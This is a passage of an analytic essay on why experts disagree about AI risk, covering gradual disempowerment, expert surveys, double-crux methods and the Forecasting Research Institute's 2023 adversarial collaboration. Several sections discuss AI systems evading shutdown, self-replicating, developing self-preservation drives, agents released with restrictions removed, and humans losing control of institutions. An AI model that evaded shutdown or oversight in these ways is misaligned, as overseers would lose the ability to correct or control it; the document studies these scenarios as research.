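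*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite combination, slow change and poor control. It points out that the economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumers, who mostly live on those wages, do about 70% of the spending. If AI takes over the work, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Households will lose income, and governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some countries that rely on oil revenue. All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. People also can't easily use one institution to repair another. If the state supports everyone with AI-generated wealth, for example, citizens will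 rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's safety case depends partly on slow deployment, which they think gives people many chances to intervene. But Kulveit and colleagues think people lose control through deployment itself, in a series of purchases that each make sense. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work, so the economy would still need people. But employers would have to keep paying for that work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew. That is only one company, but the change is of the kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

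| | AI is hard to control | AI is fairly easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change | Kokotajlo's team | Garriga-Alonso |
| Slow change | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The lower left cell needs a caveat because Kulveit and colleagues don't predict that change will take decades, although they argue that people could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that endorses their argument, warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

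The two columns also combine the question of whether a developer can make a system do what it is told with the question of whether people as a whole keep control of their institutions. Garriga-Alonso is optimistic about the first question but lists gradual disempowerment among the problems that remain. A reader could accept everything in both Garriga-Alonso's essay and *Gradual Disempowerment* without contradiction.

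Speed and control may also affect each other through politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice the danger and organise against it. People could resist because they expect a very advanced system, and their resistance could slow AI down, redirect it or cause violent conflict before such a system exists. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that they describe very little opposition.

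### Views that the table leaves out

Some people think an AI that obeys perfectly would still be dangerous. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give its users, for example to design a virus. In his view, safeguards don't solve this problem, because others can build systems without them or easily remove them. Nielsen thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. He also worries that alignment research makes things worse by speeding up progress towards dangerous abilities.

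The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast but draws a different practical conclusion. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that the leading labs are many key innovations away from it. He still wants someone to intervene against the labs, because he thinks their belief in superintelligence makes them reckless. He blames OpenAI for the Hugging Face attack, since it had removed restrictions from its agents and contained them poorly. People can therefore want to restrain the labs without sharing the superintelligence view.

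The political scientist Henry Farrell goes further and rejects the two questions behind the table. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he summarises the existing debate as "speed and shoggoths". Shoggoths are monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters, and AI researchers use them as an image of language models. Farrell draws on the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that the singularity, the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, already happened in the Industrial Revolution. Farrell thinks it is still happening. He sees language models, like markets and bureaucracies, as vast systems for processing information that no individual understands or controls. Markets condense scattered knowledge about goods into prices, and language models do something similar with written culture.

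Farrell stresses that this view starts from different assumptions than either camp's, so it is not a midpoint between them. It also explains slow adoption better than a list of bottlenecks does. New technology spreads slowly because people have to reorganise their lives and fight over who benefits. However, the view offers few predictions, and Farrell admits that social scientists are not ready to supply them. It also leaves open whether AI will soon automate AI research, which would matter a great deal even if language models resemble markets.

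### How closely experts' beliefs cluster

People can hold these beliefs in many combinations, but the two standard packages might still be by far the most common. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 111 who responded rated nine statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Field based the statements on common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

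Field reports two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to believe that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

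The beliefs are correlated, but perhaps only weakly. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that threshold one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field also picked the five statements in the network because their correlations were the strongest. The correlations can't show that experts form two groups, because they would appear even if experts were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to worried.

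About 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Field assigns the two statements to opposite worldviews, but it is reasonable to hold both, because a risk can be exaggerated and still be serious.

The sample is another weakness. Only about one person in ten responded, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Field also asked when respondents wanted AGI, but not when they expected it, so the survey provides little evidence about whether beliefs about speed and control go together.

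In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra sees a "very strong correlation" between how much people expect AI to accelerate science and industry and how much they worry about it. Those who want AI to go faster often think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. Those who fear catastrophe expect upheaval within five years or even months, and would like to stretch that to ten years. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested both groups might be aiming for the same pace, though 35 years and ten are still far apart.

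Cotra has talked to people across the range of opinion, so her impression is some evidence. But she didn't count how many of them held which beliefs, and people willing to debate AI with a safety researcher may have unusually firm and consistent views.

### Why the beliefs go together

One explanation for Cotra's correlation is that the first belief supports the second. Societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear, and Nielsen points out that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Cotra thinks uncontrollable superintelligence could follow automated AI research within a year, which would leave very little time to correct mistakes. Fast change therefore makes loss of control more likely but not certain, and slow change doesn't rule it out.

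People may also learn the beliefs together. Williams observes that many people in AI safety, or in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, have "coalesced" around the superintelligence view. A newcomer to such a community learns about fast progress, dangerous AI and the value of scenarios from the same friends and blogs, and may adopt all three beliefs without checking how well one supports another.

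People may also join a community because they already agree with it. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Cotra says that effective altruists will be disproportionately common among those who think hardest about the most extreme effects of AI. She attributes this to their way of thinking, which challenges people to speculate about the far future. But she also says that the movement's early work on new causes requires people who are "extremely willing to do unconventional things". Such people may have found extreme forecasts plausible before they joined.

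Among Field's respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, but perhaps people who were already worried were more likely to read it. Field's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

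An experiment in the same survey might have helped. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news story, then asked them to repeat their ratings. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clear effect. Field takes this as a sign that worldviews are robust. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, and reading one article for a few minutes is a poor substitute for spending years in a community.

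One result suggests that people's communities influence which beliefs they hold together. Safety researchers agreed more strongly than academics that some AI systems may deserve moral concern, averaging 4.29 out of 5 against 3.29. A system can be dangerous without having any welfare, so fearing AI doesn't logically commit anyone to caring about its welfare. The gap is large for a five-point scale, although Field describes support as similar across groups. The sample included only about seven safety researchers, so the difference could be chance.

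A fellowship could test whether its members arrive with the whole package of beliefs or learn it there by surveying all applicants before choosing any, and again a year later. Members brought the package with them if applicants already held it in the first survey, and learned it at the fellowship if only those accepted had adopted it by the second. The difference matters when counting expert opinions, because a hundred people who absorbed the same ten beliefs from the same few sources provide far less evidence than a hundred who reached them separately.

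Each camp explains its opponents' mistakes in a way that lets it dismiss their arguments without finding an error in them, and this helps keep its own beliefs together. Cotra notes that people who expect slow change see their opponents as the latest in a long line who thought a new invention would make growth take off. Television and computers didn't raise growth above its usual 2% or so a year, so people in this camp aren't impressed by a detailed story about robots building robots. People who expect fast change think that their opponents always assume some bottleneck, and that the specific ones those opponents name wouldn't hold growth to 2% or even 10%.

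### Conceding the direction but not the speed

Williams looks for a position that takes both sides seriously. He breaks the superintelligence view into three claims, about automated AI research, superintelligence and the transformation of the world. A "responsible" sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle match any human ability. Such a sceptic agrees with the superintelligence camp about where AI is heading, but expects all three developments to be slower, patchier or smaller.

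A middling estimate of speed is consistent, because speed is a quantity. But middling speeds may be unlikely if AI research feeds on itself. A reader might think returns to research of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally likely. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration lies between those values, so that reader should expect either a slowdown or an explosion, not something in between. The reader is still a moderate, but one who divides their confidence between two coherent pictures without blending them. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to mixing doesn't apply to this kind of middle position.

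Sceptics can agree about the direction of AI progress while giving up little of their position. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to become far more advanced and to have profound effects, and a forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong. The danger is that a sceptic treats each surprisingly fast advance as one more step in the agreed direction and never revises the expected speed.

The position is also less politically moderate than it looks. Williams thinks none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, so sceptics must accept that the superintelligence camp might be right, and that possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". A sceptic who gives that camp a 20% chance of being right has a strong reason to support precautions that would do little harm if it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't want governments to restrict people based on disputed probabilities,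 would oppose some of those precautions.

Finally, none of Williams's three claims is about control. Someone could accept all of them and still agree with Garriga-Alonso that AI will follow instructions. A sceptic who proved that AI will transform the world slowly would still need to answer Kulveit and colleagues.

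## Structured searches for the questions that divide the camps

Two people who disagree about AI can save a lot of time by first finding out which questions could change either person's mind. An argument about how fast AI will spread, for example, won't sway someone whose main worry is that people will lose control of it. Researchers have developed a procedure for finding these questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure how well it works.

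### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs reasoning workshops, developed a method for finding a double crux in conversation. The two people first choose a claim that one believes and the other rejects, and make it specific enough that both know what would make it true. For example, they might replace the vague claim "AI will change everything" with "the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2035".

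Each person then privately lists the beliefs their view depends on. They test each belief by imagining they learned it was false and asking whether they would still hold their view. If they would, the belief comes off the list. Many favourite arguments fail this test, because people often collect arguments for conclusions they reached on other grounds.

Next they compare lists and look for a statement they disagree about that would settle the original claim for both of them. The believer would give up the claim on learning that the statement is false, and the doubter would accept the claim on learning that the statement is true. They then discuss the statement instead of the claim. If it is still too hard to settle, they repeat the procedure on it until they reach something they can look up or test.

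Alexander's exchange with Narayanan and Kapoor stalled at the comparison stage because recursive self-improvement is a crux only for him. They could next consider whether very capable AI could remove the obstacles outside the laboratory within a few years. That question is closer to a double crux for the economic half of the dispute, but it is almost as hard to settle as the original one. They would then need to find a narrower question that it depends on, perhaps whether drug regulators would accept simulated trials.

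The method works best when a belief rests on a single reason. If someone has three independent reasons for a view, each sufficient alone, none of them is a crux, because refuting any one would leave the other two. People also have to know what would change their minds, and many may not.

### Putting numbers on a crux

The quantitative version asks how likely a candidate crux is and how much it would change someone's mind, rather than only whether it would. Each person estimates the probability of the main outcome, the probability of the crux, and the probability of the main outcome if the crux occurs. These three numbers determine the probability of the main outcome if the crux doesn't occur.

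Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define two measures of how good a crux is. The value of information is the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. To measure a change from an old probability q to a new probability p, they use

K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 10. This is the improvement in score that someone who now believes p expects from forecasting p instead of q, when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. They chose a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. If U is the main outcome and C the crux, then

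value of information = P(C) × K(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U if not C), P(U))

People who are nearly certain have little left to learn, so Rosenberg and colleagues also divide this value by its maximum, the value of knowing whether U will happen. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty about U that they expect the crux to remove.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people's forecasts would be, on average, after they learn the answer to a crux question. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between forecasts a and b as K(a, b) + K(b, a), and subtract the average disagreement afterwards from the disagreement now. Calculating that average requires a single probability for the crux, so they take the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A negative value means that the two should end up further apart on average.

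Suppose a concerned forecaster and a sceptic give the following probabilities.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, before the crux resolves | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 |
| The crux occurs | 40% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe if the crux occurs | 32% | 0.55% | 31.45 |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 12% | 0.05% | 11.95 |

Learning whether the crux occurs would remove about 5.9% of the concerned forecaster's uncertainty and 7.9% of the sceptic's. If it occurs, the concerned forecaster's estimate rises by 12 points. The sceptic's rises more than fivefold, but by less than half a point, so the gap between them grows to 31.45 points. If it doesn't occur, the gap shrinks to 11.95 points. The combined probability of the crux is about 21%, so the average gap afterwards is 16.1 points. On the logarithmic measure, disagreement falls by about a quarter.

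But the two forecasters would not agree that this will happen. The average gap afterwards is 13.9 points using the sceptic's 10%, but 19.75, almost the same as now, using the concerned forecaster's 40%. A consistent forecaster cannot expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction, so each expects any convergence to come from the other.

A question can therefore bring two consistent forecasters closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is to come true. If both gave the crux the same probability, the average gap could not fall below 19.9 points, however much each learned. The same holds for the institute's logarithmic measure. So searching only for informative questions will turn up many that don't bring forecasters closer.

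### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

An adversarial collaboration is a study that people who disagree design together, or take part in under agreed rules, to locate or settle their disagreement. The institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after the two sides in its 2022 tournament failed to persuade each other. It released the results in March 2024, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Risk Analysis, 2025).

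The institute recruited two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected all of them to give catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then through a wider search.

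The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The institute gave the sceptics essays on AI risk to read, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. Everyone debated in an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of the resulting questions, and about an hour on each of four.

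The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this slight convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. One of those three went from 60% to 30%. The two groups' final estimates almost overlapped, with the most worried sceptic at 2% and the least worried member of the concerned group at 2.4%.

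### The best cruxes

The table gives median results for some of the questions. All of them resolve by 2030 except the one about world growth.

| Question | Uncertainty removed, concerned group | Uncertainty removed, sceptics | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% | Falls by 5.4% |
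| Will two major powers be at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% | Falls by 2.1% |
| Will superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reach 5%? | 0.43% | 1.15% | Falls by 0.6% |
| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% | Falls by 0.1% |
| Will the world economy grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070? | 8.93% | 0.02% | Grows by 5.3% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% | Grows by 10.3% |

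The question about METR produced the most convergence. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, learning its answer would bring their forecasts closer together than learning the answer to any other question. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic put catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%. Their 22.7-point gap would grow to about 30 points if METR finds these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to narrow by 1.22 points on average, but they calculate that figure by applying a percentage from the logarithmic scale to the plain gap. Weighting the two plain gaps directly gives about one point.

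Most of this convergence would come from METR not finding these abilities. The median concerned participant's forecast would then drop from 25% to just under 23%, because years would have passed without the expected danger signs. If METR did find them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic put the chance of such a finding at only 1%. Some concerned participants said that it would reassure them a little, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

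Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would pay attention if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants sensibly treated such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. But then the crux is that evidence, which the question does not specify.

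The question about alignment researchers also illustrates the rule about probabilities. In the pair with the median result, one participant, whom the report calls Riley, put the chance of catastrophe at 30%. That would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic, called Claire, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would change their minds, and with that probability the average gap stays at 30 points. With Claire's probability of 1%, it rises to nearly 34. The gap is therefore expected to widen mainly because Claire expects the researchers to stay worried, which would raise Riley's forecast.

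Several popular topics mattered very little. Learning whether US growth had averaged 4% a year, or whether the government had made developers test AI before release, would not have changed the median estimate in either group. The wording may be partly responsible, since participants pointed out that US growth also exceeded 4% in the late 1990s.

One of the 33 questions has in effect already been answered yes. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would provide key pieces of the solution to either the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician working with Claude proved in November 2026, is on both of those lists. The median sceptic had given this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the sceptics were closer. Yet the question was not a crux, because by both groups' own conditional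 forecasts the result should hardly change their views of catastrophe. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI contributed to such a solution and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

The question about world growth comes closest to the dispute between Kokotajlo's team and Narayanan and Kapoor. Growth above 15% in a single year would mean that AI had transformed the economy. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance by 2070 and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. The eight argued that people could achieve such growth only if they had learned to control powerful AI. This split is good evidence that the speed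 of change and the difficulty of control are separate questions, even for people who hold firm views on both.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups disagreed less when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. It asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or reduce people's median rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

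| When the first such outcome occurs | Concerned group, median | Sceptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. Going by the last row, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of disaster over the thousand years and the sceptics 30%. The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

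Sceptics expected such a long delay because some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and societies might decide against using the most powerful systems. These reasons closely resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

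The agreement is little reason to trust either group's judgement. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a century ahead, let alone a thousand years, and two groups can arrive at similar totals for different reasons. Still, it gives a different impression of the sceptics. Many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

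### Why the groups disagreed

The institute tested four explanations for the disagreement. One, suggested by critics of the 2022 tournament, was that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. In 2023 the superforecasters had far more time and help, and at the end both groups could list most of each other's main arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion.

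"Moderate" seems right. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the lists itself, without independent judges. A commenter on its summary of the study also noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right, when they summarised the case for concern.

That omission matters because the argument reverses the one the sceptics relied on most. They reasoned that AI could destroy humanity only if a long series of things went wrong. If five independent things each have a 50% chance of going wrong, the probability of catastrophe is about 3% when it requires all five and about 97% when any one is enough. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of each step and still reach opposite conclusions, because one treats survival as the default and the other treats disaster as the default.

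The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did, but no single question accounted for much of the gap. The third explanation was that they disagreed about the longer term, and the thousand-year forecasts support this. The groups expected superhuman AI at very different times and disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

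The last explanation was a difference in basic outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

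Commenters disagreed about whether this is a general outlook. One pointed out that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that people who predict a break with history have to offer a theory, since precedent is against them. The institute could test this by giving the same people a dispute unrelated to AI, an idea it has listed for further research.

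### Weaknesses of the study

With 11 people in a group, one unusual participant can change a median. The institute checked its rankings by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same participants. The concerned group's top questions changed little in rank, but the order of many of the sceptics' questions was mostly noise.

The sceptics were also chosen for the study because they were sceptical. A participant from the concerned group commented on the institute's summary that failing to convince people chosen for disagreeing with you is very different from failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been selected for scepticism and had not changed their views either. The reply has some merit, but those superforecasters had less time and less contact with the other side. A better study would have chosen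 superforecasters at random and given them the full eight weeks.

Readers also had trouble with the wording. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the website LessWrong, one asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served them well. Another could not tell whether "evading deactivation" required a system to break into secure computers or only to rent servers and copy itself onto them, which is much easier. The best crux in the study uses this wording, so if METR found only the easier ability in 2029, the two groups could still disagree about whether it counted. One sceptic had already said that a "yes, but only barely" result would not be very alarming.

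The most serious weakness is that people may not know how they would react. The institute asked twice about a pair of AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe after such events was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the hour-long version, which was lower than the group's starting estimate. The group also expected new AI policies to make little difference, with a median of 20% if the US government adopted at least four of 12 proposed policies and about 23% if it didn't. Yet three of its members had lowered their estimates during the study because governments were starting to pay attention.

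Rounding can also hide small changes in a forecast. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and would move to 0.12% may write 0.1% again, and the formula then gives the question a value of zero for that person. This may explain some of the zeros in the results. The institute has published the individual forecasts and its code in *adversarial-collab*, so anyone can investigate this.

### Conditional trees

The 2023 study treated each crux separately, although several could happen together. A conditional tree accounts for these combinations. It starts with an early event, branches on whether that event happens, adds a later event to each branch, and gives the probability of the main outcome at the end of each path.

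For example, a forecaster might see a 30% chance that AI shows some dangerous ability by 2030. They might then put the chance of a serious accident by 2050 at 50% if the ability appears and 10% if it doesn't.

| Dangerous ability by 2030 | Serious accident by 2050 | Chance of this path | Catastrophe by 2100 on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 15% | 4% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 6% |
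| No | No | 63% | 0.5% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives an overall probability of about 4.3%. A second forecaster who changes only the 50%, lowering it to 10%, gets about 2.4%. The tree shows that they disagree about accidents, which the two totals alone would not show. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends borrowing the structure of another person's model in this way and filling in one's own numbers.

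In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts could produce better questions this way. They interviewed 21 AI experts and a few superforecasters and collected 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then made the conditional forecasts needed to calculate each question's value of information. On average, the questions for 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

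That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the questions can settle the dispute, because nine times a very small amount can still be small. All eight judges were superforecasters, so the result shows which questions would inform a group that is mostly sceptical about AI risk. The comparison also used the value of information, which can be high even for questions that widen people's disagreement.

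Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) continues the project in public. It invites anyone to forecast whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and whether four of the most informative indicators will occur. Forecasters then say how likely the main outcome is if each indicator occurs and if it doesn't. One forecast in each pair will eventually be void because its condition wasn't met, and nobody can fully score the other before 2100. LEAP, the institute's larger project since 2025, mainly tracks forecasts and does not search for cruxes.

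*Why They Disagree*, a more recent working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses conversations about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and sorts the speakers' premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral values. It traces the dispute about existential risk to causal premises, especially whether people can design a complex system to behave well or whether its behaviour emerges unplanned, and the dispute about jobs to whether theories based on past technologies still apply. Moral values played little part. This method avoids asking people to predict their own reactions, but podcast guests may give their most persuasive reasons instead of the ones that convinced them.

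### Whether the methods find cruxes

Much of what the 2023 study found restates the divide. The finding that sceptics would worry if superforecasters worried adds little to the fact that they trust superforecasters. The METR question also repeats a known difference, since the sceptics wanted demonstrations and the concerned group expected them to arrive.

Part of this is unavoidable. A sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%, so anyone who starts that low must expect to move very little. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that if one question could close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several questions might do more together: if ten independent questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, they would close about 40% of the original one. But real cruxes overlap, and the institute did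 not ask how people would react to combinations of them.

It is also unreasonable to expect eight weeks of discussion to change many minds. Even adversarial collaborations between scholars, which usually produce new data, lead to clear changes of mind in only a minority of cases. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the responses reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating and 41% said it was complicated. Participants in the AI study had only each other's arguments and the news to go on, and the news seems to have moved the concerned group more.

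The methods were better at ruling things out. The study made it much less plausible that the sceptics hadn't heard the arguments, or that a few years of economic statistics would bring the groups together, though both ideas were reasonable beforehand. The institute also discovered a split over what rapid growth would mean for safety, which it would have missed if it had asked only how likely such growth was.

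The institute can learn more in 2030, when most of the questions resolve. It could ask the same 22 people for new estimates of the probability of catastrophe and compare them with the estimates they predicted in 2023 that they would give after those outcomes. If the two sets match, conditional forecasts are a reliable way to find cruxes. If they don't, the calculations of the questions' value depend on predictions that people could not make accurately.

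Nobody appears to have put Kokotajlo's team and Narayanan and Kapoor through the same exercise. Both sides expect AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. A question can bring people closer together on average only if they disagree about the answer, so those benchmark results are unlikely to help. Questions about how quickly hospitals and law firms reorganise once capable AI is available are more promising, because the two sides expect different answers and either would have to explain a result it did not expect.

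## Conversations, joint statements and tests agreed in advance

Kokotajlo's team and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued in essays, held moderated discussions and signed a joint statement, though they have not taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise. Other researchers have tried to turn a general disagreement about AI into a bet. These efforts take far less effort than an eight-week study, and they show which questions rivals can agree to test.

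### What conversation adds to written rebuttals

Someone writing a rebuttal chooses which claims to attack, and nobody can interrupt to point out a misreading. Alexander wrote six careful objections to Narayanan and Kapoor, who felt that most of them missed the point. Kokotajlo and Narayanan made more progress in about half an hour of Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025), a podcast episode with two hosts.

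Kokotajlo agreed with Narayanan that 2027 would look much like 2025, because in "AI 2027" the technology improves rapidly inside the companies that year but transforms the economy only in 2028. One of the hosts then complained that he couldn't find where the two disagreed. Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan did not expect superintelligence soon and, separately, did not expect it to transform the economy quickly even if it came, and Narayanan accepted both points.

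They also found that they meant different things by superintelligence. Narayanan thinks AI can become only slightly better than the best people at most work, because most work is like writing, where people disagree about what is good and knowledge of the world matters more than computing power. Kokotajlo answered that being slightly better is enough to meet his definition, as long as the AI is slightly better at every relevant task, including acting on its own. He asked Narayanan to imagine a million aliens who are each slightly more capable than the best humans and whose population doubles every six months. Narayanan said this helped him pinpoint their disagreement. In his view, people can choose not to let AI systems multiply and act unsupervised.

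Kokotajlo also explained why he expects superintelligence to transform the economy in about a year. He started with the speed at which the United States converted its factories to war production in the Second World War. He then guessed that SpaceX works about five times as fast as Boeing, and that superintelligent managers might beat the best human ones by another factor of three to five. Narayanan replied with the bottleneck argument, using the example that a faster surgeon barely speeds up a hospital.

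Kokotajlo said the disagreement depends partly on whether companies will stay cautious. Narayanan cited Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave them wrong information. He expects such liability to make companies develop ways of controlling AI before they use it for anything serious. Kokotajlo agreed that companies are cautious now, but he expects politicians who fear losing to China to override that caution once superintelligence exists. No benchmark can settle this question, because it concerns how governments behave under pressure.

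At the end, the hosts asked about 2030. Kokotajlo expected a radically transformed world, though he wasn't confident of it, and Narayanan did not expect large-scale job replacement. They disagreed about a specific year, but neither gave a probability or said how many lost jobs would count as "large-scale".

### What Narayanan said would change his mind

Cotra and Narayanan did this more systematically in their April 2025 conversation. Cotra repeatedly described a possible development and asked Narayanan whether it would change his view. They discussed five kinds of evidence besides the transfer of skills from games and the convincing simulations already mentioned.

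| Observation | Narayanan's response | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2025 or 2026, a general assistant handles emails and flights well enough that he would want to use it | "It would significantly change my evaluation" | Undecided, because they set no standard of reliability |
| A small team builds a reliable agent for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | "Super convincing" | Undecided for the same reason |
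| Developers teach AI a real-world skill, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory | The most convincing kind of experiment | No clean test, since outsiders don't know what the models trained on |
| AI companies let AI act as team leads, handle purchasing and move large sums of money | Would substantially change his views | Partly, since AI does much of the research work but people still direct it |
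| Better AI helps attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity | Would suggest a level of AI at which to consider "where to apply the brakes" | AI has found thousands of unknown flaws, but that doesn't show which side gains more |

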